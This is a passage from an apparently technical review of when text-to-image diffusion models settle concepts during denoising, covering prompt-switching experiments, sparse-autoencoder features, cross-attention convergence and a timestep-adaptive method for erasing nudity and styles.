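| SD 2.1 | 0.46 | 54% | 0.58 | 42% |
| SDXL | 0.41 | 59% | 0.53 | 47% |
| SD 3.5 | 0.53 | 47% | 0.62 | 38% |

On Stable Diffusion 2.1, the accessory still appeared half the time when it was added to the prompt at step 27 of 50, but a 70% success rate required adding it by step 21.

This order agrees with the two-class calculation. Turning noon into night changes the brightness of almost the whole picture, while adding a pair of glasses changes only a small area, so heavy noise hides the glasses longer. Style's place in the order is disputed, because *Not All Steps Matter* (2026) concludes that erasing a style requires effort throughout the run. A later section discusses why studies disagree.

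A category's mean $\tau_{70}$ leaves out any concept whose curve never reaches 70%, because its $\tau_{70}$ is undefined. The mean may therefore cover fewer concepts than the category's mean $\tau_{50}$, and the missing concepts are the ones hardest for the model to add.

### The setting changes the timing

A cat can be added to the prompt for a living room later in generation than a horse can and still appear in the picture. Sammani and colleagues found the same pattern for other concepts that are unusual in their setting. Medical scrubs had to enter the prompt earlier for a street than for a hospital, while a suit had to enter earlier for a hospital. A baby could be added later at a playground than at a bus stop, and a teenager could be added later at a bus stop. Female football players and male cashiers also had to enter the prompt earlier than more typical combinations of gender and job.

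Even for style, which settles early on average, the timing depends on the subject. In pictures of a bowl of fruit, the chance of changing the style fell to zero about halfway through the run, but in kitchen interiors the style could be changed for longer. For age, the curves were almost the same in two different settings. An erasure window based on a category average could therefore be right for most prompts but close too soon for a concept in its most natural surroundings, where it can return latest.

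Part of the explanation is probably that the training data contained few horses in living rooms, so the prompt has to overcome a strong bias against them. Another part is that, by the time the horse enters the prompt, a sofa may already occupy the space where it would stand. Huberman and colleagues saw this effect when they prompted Flux for a snowman in a desert. When they added the snowman to the prompt as late as step 5 of 50, it came out smaller because the layout had already left little room for it. In other cases, an object added late without a stand-in could fail to appear at all.

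Starting with a prompt for an object of a suitable shape reserved space for the intended object. A camping tent in a bedroom started as a pillow fort, and a mother duck guarding rubber ducks started as ducklings. This complicates comparisons between PCI's categories, because the prompt "a person" already produces someone who can become old, while "a park" produces nothing that can become a horse. Object timings therefore depend partly on whether the scene has a free space of the right size, while age timings mostly don't.

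An older experiment shows that how late a prompt can be switched depends on what the new concept replaces. *Approximate Caching for Efficiently Serving Diffusion Models* (2023) describes a system that saves computing time by reusing partly denoised images for new prompts. A brown horse in a field could still turn white if the prompt changed after 10 steps, but not after 15, while it could still become a bear after 20. This may be because a bear can keep the brown colour and much of the four-legged outline, whereas a white horse needs a different colour over a large area. The results therefore don't establish that the horse's colour settled before its species.

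Adding two concepts to the prompt at once usually made little difference. In five examples on SD 2.1, Sammani and colleagues compared each concept's curve when added alone with its curve when added alongside another. The two curves nearly coincided for pairs such as a coat and snowy weather. The exception was "female" with "sketch", which could both be added later together than either could alone. Five examples are too few to say how common such interactions are, but the interactions would matter to anyone erasing one concept from prompts that contain several.

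### Do rectified-flow models really commit earlier?

The two rectified-flow models generally fixed concepts earlier than the diffusion models, and their success fell more abruptly. In SD 3.5, physical traits had a $\tau_{50}$ of 0.69, so they had to enter the prompt by about step 15 of 50. Accessories were the exception and could be added to the prompt until about the middle of the run. SD 2.1 allowed later changes, but its success declined more gradually, so the outcome is uncertain over a wider range of steps.

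These comparisons use positions in the run, and equal positions don't mean equal noise. A rectified-flow model mixes image and noise as

$$x_\sigma=(1-\sigma)\,x_0+\sigma\,\varepsilon ,$$

and its sampler may space the noise levels unevenly. In an example from the *MOSS-Image Technical Report* (2026), a sampler with a fraction $u$ of its run remaining works at noise level

$$\sigma=\frac{3u}{1+2u}.$$

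This shift keeps the noise high for longer. Halfway through the run, $\sigma$ is 0.75 instead of 0.5.

For accessories, whether SD 3.5 crosses earlier or later than SD 2.1 in terms of noise depends on how its noise levels are spaced. SD 2.1 crosses at $\tau=0.46$, where the weight on the noise is about 1.4 times the weight on the image under Stable Diffusion's noise schedule. Sammani and colleagues kept each model's released sampler settings and list evenly spaced timesteps for SD 3.5. If its noise levels are evenly spaced too, its crossing at $\tau=0.53$ comes when the noise has 1.1 times the weight of the image, slightly later than in SD 2.1. With the shift above, the same crossing comes at $\sigma=0.77$ and a ratio of 3.4, which is much earlier.

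Someone choosing steps on a particular model needs to know the position in the run, which PCI measures. The results are weaker evidence that rectified-flow training itself makes image content settle at higher noise, because the models also differ in architecture, text encoders and training data, and no experiment here changes one of these while keeping the others fixed.

### Taking the concept out instead

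Running PCI in reverse comes closest to erasure. The run starts with the concept prompt and switches to the base prompt, and the judge then checks whether the concept is gone. Sammani and colleagues call the resulting score Concept Deletion Success, even though a high score means that the concept survived the switch.

Switching the prompt to delete a concept stopped working considerably earlier in the run than switching it to insert one. The researchers tested both on SD 2.1 and SDXL, with 100 seeds and one base prompt per concept. Earlier experiments also found that a prompt's influence can persist after it is removed. *Conditional Image Generation with Pretrained Generative Model* (2023) reports that replacing the prompt for the last 40% of the run still gave an image that matched the first prompt. *Towards Understanding the Working Mechanism of Text-to-Image Diffusion Model* (2024) reports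 that withdrawing the prompt removed its influence only when it was absent during the noisiest steps.

Sammani and colleagues suggest that starting with the concept primes the model toward it. The two-class calculation gives a more exact explanation. Insertion replaces a neutral prompt with one that names the concept, and deletion does the reverse. Switching from "an old person" to "a person" does little to change an old face that has already begun to form, because an old face fits both prompts.

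In the earlier example, a prompt that made one class 99 times as common as the other could overturn the choice between two similar classes until about step 34 of 50. Inserting a concept with an equally strong prompt works until the same step. If one image in five would show the concept under the base prompt anyway, switching to that prompt to delete the concept adds only $\ln 4\approx1.4$ to the log-odds against it, instead of 4.6, and deletion fails from about step 20. These numbers are only illustrative, but insertion works until a later step than deletion even though the image settles between the same two classes in both cases.

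The same calculation suggests why an eraser may succeed where deleting the word from the prompt fails. A negative prompt or a model trained with ESD steers generation away from the concept, while deletion only stops steering toward it. If steering away made the concept's absence 99 times as likely, removal would remain possible until about step 34, as insertion does. The deletion curve is therefore a fair guide to the effect of deleting the word, but it should underestimate how late an active eraser can start.

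The researchers did not use deletion as their main measure because they found it less stable and harder to interpret across concepts and models. One complication is that some concepts are either present or absent, while others have a definite opposite. Removing a hat leaves a bare head, but removing "night" means generating another time of day, which can make the curve steeper or more gradual. Another is that some concepts appear unprompted. If one portrait in five shows an old person unprompted, even perfect deletion leaves an old person in a fifth of the images. Using only seeds whose base image lacks the concept would avoid this.

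### Errors by the judge

Every point on a PCI curve depends on a vision-language model's answer. As a check, the team compared four such models on six animals generated by SD 2.1, and the curves nearly coincided. This is reassuring for animals, which are easy to recognise, but it is weaker evidence that the curves are reliable for ethnicity or season. The four models could also agree because they make the same mistakes.

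Such models tend to say "yes" too often. *System-Mediated Attention Imbalances Make Vision-Language Models Say Yes* (2026) measures this bias as the share of "yes" answers minus the share of questions whose correct answer is "yes". *VaPR* (2025) found the tendency in versions of Qwen2.5-VL, the family that includes PCI's main judge, on a deliberately difficult set of questions.

How much would this bias move the crossing times? If the judge recognises a present concept with probability $s$ and wrongly reports an absent one with probability $f$, the measured success is

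$$C_{\text{measured}}=s\,C+f\,(1-C).$$

*CAST* (2026) gives error counts for an older model, LLaVA-1.5, asked whether common objects are in a picture. It answered "yes" for 1,360 of 1,500 objects that were there and 274 of 1,500 that weren't, so $s=0.91$ and $f=0.18$. With such a judge, a measured success rate of 50% would correspond to a true rate of 44%, and a measured 70% to 71%. Errors of this size would hardly change $\tau_{50}$ or $\tau_{70}$. They would distort the end of the curve much more, because a concept that never appeared would still score 18%, and it would be impossible to tell from the curve when an eraser could safely stop.

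Seed screening gives PCI some protection against false alarms. When the switch comes very late, the finished image is almost the same as the base image, for which the judge has already answered "no". The fruit-bowl curve fell to zero for very late switches, as it should if false alarms are rare there. Screening helps less for switches near the middle of the run, where the image has changed enough that false alarms can occur again.

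Judges can also fail on one kind of question while doing well on others. *DifFRACT* (2026), a study of the internal features that produce parts of an image in Flux, compared a vision-language model with human annotators in five experiments. In four, the model agreed with a person about as often as two people agreed with each other. In the fifth, it agreed with a person 49% of the time, compared with 79% between people. Using the model's labels in that experiment lowered one measured success rate from 87.5% to 37.5%. An error that large would easily move a PCI crossing. Sammani and colleagues report agreement between models, not with people, so their checks don't rule out such errors in the harder categories.

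Abstract concepts are even harder to judge because people may disagree about them. In a test with "art", "creative" and "elegant", three larger judge models produced similar curves, but the smallest produced lower scores and a steeper decline. With Qwen's 3-billion-parameter model, "art" and "creative" began at about 80% and fell below 50% much earlier than "elegant". These curves depend on both the generator's timing and what the judge model classifies as creative.

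### What the success curve leaves out

A single curve is less precise than it looks, because with 100 seeds, a measured success rate of 50% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 40% to 60%. On SD 2.1, the success rate for accessories fell from 70% to 50% over 12% of the run, so an error of ten percentage points would shift the point where the curve crosses 50% by about three steps in a 50-step run. Averages over many concepts vary less. The order of events stayed the same when the team tried five wordings of the base prompt for animals, handmade objects and actions, although the success rates shifted slightly.

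A "yes" also doesn't measure how strongly the concept appears, so a faint beard and a full one count the same. To examine strength, the researchers mapped how much each part of the image attended to the concept's word. The attention was stronger and more concentrated after early switches. But the maps average over all steps, and an early switch keeps the word in the prompt for more of them, which could explain some of the difference.

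Nor does the curve show whether the concept joined the original picture or came with a new one. Sammani and colleagues measured this when they used PCI to edit images, with 88 pairs of prompts and 20 seeds for each. They compared CLIP's vectors for the base image and the edited one, where a higher similarity means that more of the original survived, and measured how well the change in the image matched the change in the prompt:

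| Switch at | Similarity to the base image | Match to the intended change |
|---|---|---|
| $\tau_{30}$ | 0.93 | 0.10 |
| $\tau_{50}$ | 0.89 | 0.14 |
| $\tau_{70}$ | 0.84 | 0.17 |
| $\tau_{90}$ | 0.77 | 0.20 |

Switching the prompt earlier adds the new concept more reliably but changes more of the rest of the image. The researchers recommend switching between $\tau_{50}$ and $\tau_{70}$ and report that this beats two established editing methods on every measure. That result holds at $\tau_{50}$, but by $\tau_{60}$ one of those methods, NTI+P2P, preserves slightly more of the original image. Erasure involves the same tradeoff, because switching the prompt early enough to keep a concept out also affects the steps that set the layout, lighting and background.

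## What a model's internal features show at each step

With prompt switching, researchers judge only the finished picture. *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models* (Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi, 2025) uses sparse autoencoders to study the activations of Stable Diffusion 1.4, which are the numbers its layers compute. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a larger network's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Researchers call each direction a feature, and many features match something a person can name, such as a face or a pavement.

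The team recorded what three blocks in and around the middle of the U-Net contributed at the start, middle and end of a 50-step run. They trained a separate autoencoder for each block and moment. Each autoencoder had 5,120 features, of which at most 10 or 20 could be active at any location. With 20 active features, the middle block's autoencoders accounted for 57% to 63% of the variation in its activations. The remaining variation may therefore contain properties that no feature reveals.

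### Reading the layout before anything is visible

To name the features, the researchers generated images from 40,000 prompts and used object-recognition software to outline the objects in them. They gave a feature an object's name if the region where it was active overlapped the outlined object with an intersection over union (IoU) above 0.5. IoU is the area two regions share divided by the total area they cover.

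With these names, a program can predict where an object will appear in the finished image. At each location, it converts the names of the most active features into a word vector, a list of numbers that is similar for words with similar meanings. The locations whose vectors are close enough to the vector for "church" form the church's predicted outline. Tinaz and colleagues did this for the nouns in 5,000 new prompts and compared the predictions with the finished images.

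At the first step, when the input is pure noise, features from the middle block predicted the outlines with an IoU of about 0.26, which for two regions of equal size means an overlap of about 41%. The provisional clean image at this step shows nothing recognisable. The score is modest, and some of it may reflect how images are usually composed, since guessing that every object sits near the centre would also score above zero. But the middle block has only 8 by 8 locations, which limits its precision, and a later block with 16 by 16 locations did better.

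Predicting the layout this early is possible because, in a deterministic run, the starting noise and the prompt already determine the whole image. Features from the unprompted half of classifier-free guidance also predicted the layout at the first step, though less accurately. That half receives only noise, so the noise probably contains some information about the layout. This would fit Lin and colleagues' finding that networks learn to treat the coarsest patterns in almost pure noise as traces of a picture.

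The predictions improved until about the midpoint and then levelled off. Tinaz and colleagues take this as a sign that the layout is mostly settled by then. The levelling off is partly an artefact, because the late predictions were often more accurate than the software's outlines. In one late prediction, the outline of a church left out its doors and windows, presumably because more specific features covered those areas instead. Attempts to change the layout give better evidence that it has settled.

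### Pushing on the features

The researchers divided the run into an early stage (roughly steps 0 to 19 of 50), a middle stage (20 to 39) and a late stage (40 to 49), and altered the middle block's output in one stage at a time. To move an object into one quarter of the picture, they strengthened its features there and weakened them elsewhere:

$$\tilde\Delta_{ij}=\begin{cases}\Delta_{ij}+\beta_{ij}\sum_c f_c & \text{inside the chosen quarter}\\[2pt] \Delta_{ij}-\sum_c f_c & \text{elsewhere.}\end{cases}$$

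Here $\Delta_{ij}$ is what the block adds at location $(i,j)$, the $f_c$ are the directions of the features named after the object, and $\beta_{ij}$ is the strength of the intervention, scaled to the feature activity already there. To change the style, the researchers added a single feature's direction across the whole image. The three target features were associated with cartoons, paintings, and beaches with sea and sand.

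The researchers located the moved objects with CLIPSeg, an automatic segmentation model. A move counted as a success if the object's centre of mass fell in the intended quarter, so chance is 25%. The test covered ten objects, including a bee, a book and a door. For style, the researchers generated images from 1,000 prompts and counted a success whenever the altered image had a higher CLIP similarity to the target than the original did. They also used LPIPS, a score of perceptual difference that is 0 for identical images, to measure how much the picture changed overall.

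| Stage | Object in the chosen quarter | Image closer to target style | Mean rise in CLIP similarity | Overall change (LPIPS) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 80% | 69% | 0.007 | 0.653 |
| Middle | 35% | 93% | 0.021 | 0.385 |
| Late | 23% | 78% | 0.006 | 0.114 |

Early pushes moved objects but did not produce a consistent style. When the researchers added the cartoon feature early, the composition changed but the image still didn't look like a cartoon. In the middle stage, style pushes gave images a cartoon look or a sandy texture without moving the objects, while pushes meant to move an object mostly distorted the picture. In one case, a push meant to move a large book turned a teacup into a second book. Late pushes of either kind changed only small details of texture.

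The style percentages make the early and late pushes look more successful than they were. Even a slight rise in similarity counts as a success, so random changes would succeed about half the time. The average rise is more informative, and it was about three times as large in the middle stage as in the others. The target is also questionable because it averages CLIP's vectors for the object names attached to the feature, so an image could move closer to "sea and sand" by gaining a beach without changing style.

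### Why a failed push may not mean the image has settled

Tinaz and colleagues used different strengths to push objects at each stage, with 4,000 in the early stage, 400 in the middle and 1,000 in the late stage. They suggest the early push had to be large because part of the signal bypasses the middle block through the U-Net's skip connections, and because they didn't change the unprompted half of guidance. The middle-stage push already caused distortions, so a stronger one might only have ruined the image. Still, the experiment doesn't show that a push of equal strength works early and fails later.

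The choice of style features favoured the middle stage, because the researchers picked the three features by looking at images that activated them at the midpoint, then found counterparts for the other stages by comparing word vectors. Early features are also vaguer. The names given to a single feature had an average similarity of 0.588 to their common centre at the first step, compared with 0.664 at the last.

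The push may also have been in the wrong part of the network. Lei and Yao (2026), in *SharedSAE*, trained one dictionary on four blocks and all 50 steps of SDXL, so they could follow the same feature through a run. Activity related to a concept began mainly in the earliest block and moved towards later blocks as generation proceeded. If Stable Diffusion 1.4 behaves similarly, a late push on the middle block could fail because the relevant activity is elsewhere. Lei and Yao's eraser suppresses features in all four blocks throughout the run. On 142 prompts that tend to produce nudity, it cut the number of images flagged by the NudeNet detector from 59 to 1. Because the eraser acted at every step, this result can't show which steps were necessary.

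Early pushes may have failed to change the style because later steps removed what they had begun to introduce. An early push stops after about 20 steps, and the original prompt guides the remaining 30. In PCI, a prompt that names a style early keeps naming it until the end. This difference could explain why PCI found that a style usually has to enter the prompt early, even though pushes succeeded in the middle stage.

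### A feature can be readable before it is fixed

A property is readable at a step if the activations there predict it better than chance. It is causally fixed if a specified change, made from that step onward, no longer alters it. In Tinaz and colleagues' experiments, layout was readable but not fixed at the first step, because they could predict roughly where an object would appear and could also make it appear somewhere else.

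The two-class calculation from earlier shows that a property becomes readable as soon as the log-odds differ from zero, but is fixed only when they exceed what the intervention can add. For a typical plus-class image at $a=0.5$, the log-odds are 0.5, a probability of 62%. An observer can already do better than guessing, but the new prompt in that example shifts the log-odds by 4.6 the other way, which easily overturns the outcome. At $a=2$ the log-odds are 8, and the same prompt no longer overturns it.

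A readable feature also doesn't show when its content arrived, because an autoencoder trained on a single step can't separate new content from content carried forward. Yeung, Poduval and colleagues (2026), in *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models*, sampled the activations of Stable Diffusion 1.5 every ten steps and used linear models to predict each sample from the one before. The predictions accounted for 67% of the variation, so most of what a researcher can read at one step was already there ten steps earlier. The team therefore trained their autoencoder on the starting activations and on what the predictions missed at each later sample. When they switched the prompt at a known step, they could recover the time of the change from the few features that changed most.

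An erasure method could use internal features to detect a concept early. If it waits until the concept is visible in the provisional image, it may miss steps at which the features already indicate the concept. Finding the last step at which the method can start and still work requires running it from different steps and checking the finished images.

### When the network stops needing the text

Features in the middle of the network reflect both the prompt and the half-formed image. In *Cross-Attention Makes Inference Cumbersome in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) examined the cross-attention layers, where the prompt enters the network. They generated images from 1,000 captions with Stable Diffusion 2.1 and measured how much these layers' outputs changed from one step to the next. The changes shrank towards zero within 5 to 10 steps.

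A constant output can still matter, because the layer keeps adding it to the image features at every step. The researchers therefore replaced the prompt with an empty one for part of a 25-step run:

| When the model received the prompt | FID |
|---|---|
| Throughout | 22.61 |
| First 3 steps only | 29.28 |
| First 5 steps only | 20.86 |
| First 10 steps only | 21.82 |
| Only after the first 10 steps | 53.27 |

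Dropping the text after step 5 or 10 slightly improved FID. Classifier-free guidance makes images resemble one another, and an empty prompt switches it off, which may explain the improvement. Withholding the text at the beginning was far more damaging, especially on SDXL, where FID rose from 24.6 to 108.7. But in a 100-step run on Stable Diffusion 2.1, withholding the text for the first 25 steps raised FID only from 22.2 to 26.4, while withholding it for the first 20 steps of a 50-step run raised it to 48.4. The prompt can apparently still have much of its effect when it is introduced after a quarter of the run, but less after two fifths.

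FID ignores the prompt, so these figures can't show that every detail survived. Zhang and colleagues tested prompt-following for their speed-up method, TGATE, which stores the cross-attention outputs at a chosen step and reuses them afterwards. On Stable Diffusion 2.1, the score for colour accuracy fell from 43.3 to 42.0, and the score for textures from 47.2 to 45.3. These losses are small, but TGATE freezes the text's influence instead of removing it, so dropping the text altogether could lower the scores further.

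Cross-attention outputs converge while the prompt stays the same, but a new prompt brings new keys and values, so the network may still respond to it. On the same model, PCI could still add accessories about half the time just past the midpoint of the run, well after cross-attention usually settles. An eraser that changes the keys and values can therefore still affect the image late in the run. Deleting a word from the prompt that late is less promising, because self-attention can keep building the object and becomes more important as the run proceeds. In PixArt-alpha, reusing old self-attention outputs late in the run raised FID from 11.3 to 19.2, while reusing them early raised it only to 11.8.

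### Objects, then relations, then attributes

*Enhancing Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformer via Split-Text Conditioning* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses the convergence result to decide when to emphasise different parts of a prompt. Its system, DiT-ST, builds on the transformer design of Stable Diffusion 3. A language model splits each caption into objects ("bird"), relations ("bird stands near water") and attributes ("the bird is small"). DiT-ST then gives the network extra input of each kind at a different time. Objects come at the start, relations after about 5% of the run and attributes after about 40%, assuming the paper's timesteps count from the start of generation. Attributes are added when cross-attention stops changing, and relations are added at a bend in the signal-to-noise curve.

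The extra doses raised the CLIP score from 32.81 to 34.09, but only in this order. The other five orders scored between 29.41 and 32.52, all lower than with no extra doses. Putting attributes first and objects last lowered the score most. Giving the attributes after 20% of the run instead of 40% reduced the score to 31.26, and waiting until 60% reduced it to 32.83.

These results are weaker evidence about when attributes form than they may seem. The designers chose the order in advance, based on earlier work on diffusion timing, and trained the system with a loss term for the staged text. Other orders may therefore score badly partly because they differ from the schedule used in training. The network also receives the complete caption at every step, so the experiment measures when repeating part of the caption helps, and an attribute could begin to form well before then.

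## Suppressing a concept in one part of the denoising run at a time

The most direct way to test which steps matter for erasure is to switch an eraser on for only a few steps, leave the prompt unchanged, and count how often the concept still appears. In *Not All Steps Matter*, Bandara, Kumari and Cheung did this for nudity on Stable Diffusion 1.4. Suppressing nudity in the first five of 30 steps had more than half the effect of suppressing it throughout the run, while suppressing it in the last ten had almost no effect. They also used this result to design an eraser, Timestep-Adaptive Spectral Nullification (TASN), which acts strongly at steps where the concept's name has a large effect on the network and weakly at the others.

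### Splitting the prompt's influence into directions

TASN is a modified version of Spectral Nullification (SN), an eraser from Bae, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Dissection of Cross-Attention Subspaces in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*. Both work inside the cross-attention layers. Each layer contains several heads, which carry out the same attention calculation with different weights. Head $h$ adds

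$$A^{(h)}(f,c)\; c\,W_{OV}^{(h)}$$

to the image features $f$. The attention weights $A^{(h)}$, which match image locations to the tokens of the text $c$, change from step to step as the image changes. The matrix $W_{OV}^{(h)}$ combines the value matrix with the head's output matrix. It determines what a token contributes, and it stays the same throughout the run.

Any matrix can be written as a sum of simple terms by singular value decomposition:

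$$W_{OV}^{(h)}=\sum_i \sigma_i\,u_i v_i^{\top}.$$

Each term takes the text vector's component along the direction $u_i$, multiplies it by $\sigma_i$, and adds that much of the direction $v_i$ to the image features. Within a head, the $u_i$ are at right angles to one another, as are the $v_i$, so deleting one term leaves the others unchanged.

To find the channels that carry a concept, Bae and colleagues compared pairs of prompts such as "a mountain" and "a mountain in Van Gogh style". They averaged each prompt's token vectors into one vector $\bar c$ and scored every channel by

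$$s_i=\sigma_i\big(\langle \bar c_{\text{concept}},u_i\rangle-\langle \bar c_{\text{base}},u_i\rangle\big).$$

SN ranks the channels of all heads by the size of this score and deletes the top 20%. Like ESD, it acts at every step.

A fifth of all channels is a lot to delete, and many of them also affect other content. When Bae and colleagues generated images with only the selected channels switched on, the Van Gogh channels produced brushwork without a scene, but the nudity channels produced whole human figures with their surroundings. Deleting the nudity channels could therefore harm pictures of clothed people. Removing 15% to 20% of the channels eliminated the concept, while removing more than 30% could degrade the whole image.

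### How concept energy fades during a run

SN's ranking uses only the text, so it can't show when a channel is active. Bandara and colleagues therefore ran pairs of prompts such as "A photo of a woman" and "A photo of a nude woman" and recorded what the cross-attention layers added at each step. Write $\Delta_k(p)_n$ for the addition at step $k$ and location $n$ under prompt $p$. The activity of channel $i$ is

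$$\delta_i(k)=\left|\left\langle \frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\big[\Delta_k(p_{\text{concept}})_n-\Delta_k(p_{\text{base}})_n\big],\;v_i\right\rangle\right| .$$

After averaging this over six pairs of prompts to get $\bar\delta_i(k)$, the team combined all channels into one number, the concept energy:

$$E_c(k)=\sqrt{\sum_i \bar\delta_i(k)^2}.$$

Energy is high at a step if naming the concept greatly changes what the layers add at that step. The measure averages over locations first, so opposite changes in two parts of the image cancel out. It therefore suits concepts that affect the whole image better than concepts confined to one corner.

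The researchers measured 36 concepts in three groups of twelve:

- **Unsafe content:** violence, blood, gore, self-harm, weapon, fire, nudity, sexual content, harassment, hate symbol, drug use and alcohol abuse.
- **Objects:** church, car, dog, house, flower, air balloon, bridge, mountain, clock, umbrella, guitar and pizza.
- **Styles:** Van Gogh, Picasso, Monet, Rembrandt, Klimt, Dali, watercolour, oil painting, anime, sketch, pixel art and comic book.

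The table gives the step by which half and 90% of each group's energy had been spent, out of 30, with the standard error across the twelve concepts:

| Group | SD 1.4, half | SD 1.4, 90% | SDXL, half | SDXL, 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe content | 4.2 ± 0.8 | 13.6 ± 1.2 | 5.2 ± 0.7 | 14.9 ± 1.3 |
| Objects | 6.3 ± 0.9 | 18.1 ± 1.4 | 7.2 ± 1.0 | 19.6 ± 1.1 |
| Styles | 8.7 ± 1.1 | 22.4 ± 1.7 | 9.9 ± 0.9 | 23.2 ± 1.6 |

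The order is the same on both models. In a 50-step run, the halfway points on Stable Diffusion 1.4 would fall near steps 7, 10 and 14, so even for styles, half the energy comes in the first third of the run.

The gap between unsafe content and styles is more than three times its standard error on both models. The position of objects between them is less certain, because each neighbouring gap is only about 1.6 to 2 standard errors. Concepts also vary widely within a group. A standard error of 0.8 across twelve concepts implies a standard deviation of nearly three steps, which is larger than the gap between unsafe content and objects. The unsafe group is also defined by policy rather than appearance. A weapon or a fire is also an object, and a hate symbol may look more like a drawing than like a scene of violence.

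Does the fading belong to the concept, or do all signals in cross-attention fade? To find out, the team calculated how well a word $w$ matches the active channels,

$$A_w(k)=\sum_i \big|\langle \Delta c_w,u_i\rangle\big|\,\sigma_i\,\bar\delta_i(k),$$

where $\Delta c_w$ is the change that the word makes to the text vector, and subtracted the average for unrelated words such as "algorithm". The curve for a word like "nude" started high and fell, while those for unrelated words stayed near zero. But $\bar\delta_i(k)$ is the only part of the formula that changes during the run. If every signal in cross-attention faded at the same rate, "nude" would still start high and fall. The check shows that the active channels match the concept's name, but not that the fading is specific to the concept. The differences between groups are better evidence, since a general fade would affect all three alike.

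The groups also depend on different parts of the network. The five most active of the 128 heads accounted for 23.0% of the contribution for unsafe content, 22.3% for objects and 18.0% for styles. For unsafe content and objects, these heads were mostly in the middle of the U-Net, but styles also relied on later blocks. This may be another reason Tinaz and colleagues had mixed success when they changed styles through the middle block alone.

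### What each window removes

Energy is a measurement of the network, so the team ran a separate experiment to test whether suppressing the concept during high-energy steps keeps it out of the image. They applied plain SN to one window of steps at a time, using P4D, a set of adversarial prompts designed to produce nudity. They used NudeNet to detect nudity in the finished images and calculated CLIP scores using 1,000 harmless COCO captions.

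| Steps with suppression | ASR | Reduction in points | Share of energy | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.76% | – | – | 31.54 |
| 0–5 | 37.85% | 31.91 | 43% | 31.47 |
| 5–10 | 57.64% | 12.12 | 23% | 31.41 |
| 10–20 | 63.18% | 6.58 | 22% | 31.24 |
| 20–30 | 67.43% | 2.33 | 12% | 31.12 |
| All | 18.54% | 51.22 | 100% | 30.64 |

The windows have different lengths, so their effects are easier to compare per step. Suppression lowered the attack success rate by 6.4 points per step in the first window, 2.4 in the second, 0.7 in the third and 0.2 in the last. The small effect at the end fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that the network depends on the prompt mainly at the start.

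Still, suppressing only the first window was far from enough. When the eraser stopped after five steps, the share of prompts that produced nudity was 19 percentage points higher than when it continued to the end.

The four separate reductions add up to 52.9 points, compared with 51.2 for suppression throughout, so the windows' effects are nearly additive. The sum would be much larger than the total if suppression in any one of several windows were enough to keep nudity out, since the same reduction would be counted more than once, and much smaller if suppression had to cover the whole run to have any effect.

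Assuming instead that nudity has an independent chance of surviving each window leads to a slightly different conclusion. The survival rates are 54%, 83%, 91% and 97% of the original, and multiplying them predicts a success rate of 27% for suppression throughout. The measured rate was 18.54%, so under this assumption the windows reinforce one another. With either method, starting late seems to weaken the erasure. The team didn't test an eraser that starts at step 5 and continues to the end, but adding the reductions predicts a success rate of about 49%, and multiplying the survival rates predicts about 50%.

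These calculations need wide margins of error. In Bae and colleagues' table for SN and earlier erasers, every P4D score equals a whole number of successes out of 205, such as 143 for the unedited model. With one image for each of 205 prompts, a score of 37.85% has a 95% confidence interval of about 31% to 45%, and the reduction from the last window is about five prompts. The four window scores do not equal whole numbers out of 205. They may be averages over several runs, but *Not All Steps Matter* gives neither a number of runs nor error ranges for its success rates. Errors of this size are too small to explain the first window's large advantage, but the close match between 52.9 and 51.2 could be partly luck.

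The shares of energy rank the windows correctly but understate the difference between them. Each 1% of the energy corresponds to a reduction of 0.74 points in the first window and 0.19 in the last, so the same push from the prompt has about four times as much effect at the start as at the end. One likely reason is that an early push affects everything the network generates afterwards.

The shares also show that nudity is not typical of its group. Interpolating between 43% at step 5 and 66% at step 10 puts its halfway point at about step 6.5, not 4.2. Step 6.5 is close to the average for objects.

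### From energy to a schedule

TASN's schedule comes from asking how to remove a given amount of a concept with the least damage. Let $r_k$ be the strength of suppression at step $k$, where 0 leaves the selected channels alone and 1 deletes them. The researchers divide the signal in these channels into a part of size $c_k$ that carries the concept and a remainder of size $g_k$ that carries other things. They assume that removal grows in proportion to $r_kc_k$ and that damage grows with the square of $r_kg_k$. The problem is then to minimise

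$$\sum_k r_k^2g_k^2\qquad\text{while keeping}\qquad \sum_k r_kc_k\ge R ,$$

where $R$ is the required amount of removal. With a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ for the constraint, setting the derivative with respect to each $r_k$ to zero gives

$$2r_kg_k^2=\lambda c_k,\qquad\text{so}\qquad r_k=\frac{\lambda c_k}{2g_k^2}.$$

If $g_k$ is the same at every step, the best strength is proportional to $c_k$. In a two-step run with $c_1=3$, $c_2=1$, $g_1=g_2=1$ and $R=2$, equal suppression needs $r=0.5$ at both steps and does $0.25+0.25=0.50$ of damage. Proportional suppression, with strengths of 0.6 and 0.2, removes the same amount but does $0.36+0.04=0.40$ of damage.

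In practice, TASN uses the measured energy in place of $c_k$:

$$r_k=(1-\alpha_{\min})\left(\frac{E_c(k)}{\max_j E_c(j)}\right)^{\gamma}.$$

The default settings are $\alpha_{\min}=0$ and $\gamma=1$, so suppression is complete at the step with the most energy and proportionally weaker at the others. For nudity, the first five steps average 8.6% of the energy each, while the last ten hold 12% in total, or 1.2% each on average. The peak step must hold at least 8.6%, so a typical late step gets a strength of at most $1.2/8.6\approx0.14$, which means the eraser removes at most 14% of what each selected channel adds there. Setting $\gamma=2$ would lower that limit to about 2%, and $\gamma=0.5$ would raise it to 37%.

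TASN also changes which channels it selects during the run. At each step, it keeps only the channels from SN's 20% whose activity is at least a tenth of the most active channel's. This set shrinks quickly for unsafe content and objects. The set for styles is smaller at first but shrinks more slowly, and by the middle of the run it is the largest of the three.

The researchers' own check supported the assumption that $g_k$ stays roughly constant. Its square varied by 9.4% of its mean over the run, compared with 67.1% for the energy. But $g_k$ is only a proxy for damage to the picture, which the window experiment measured more directly. Suppression lowered the CLIP score by 0.014 per step in the first window and by 0.042 per step in the last. If suppressing later steps really does three times as much damage, the best schedule would suppress them even less than TASN does. The differences are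 small, though, and CLIP scores are a rough measure of quality.

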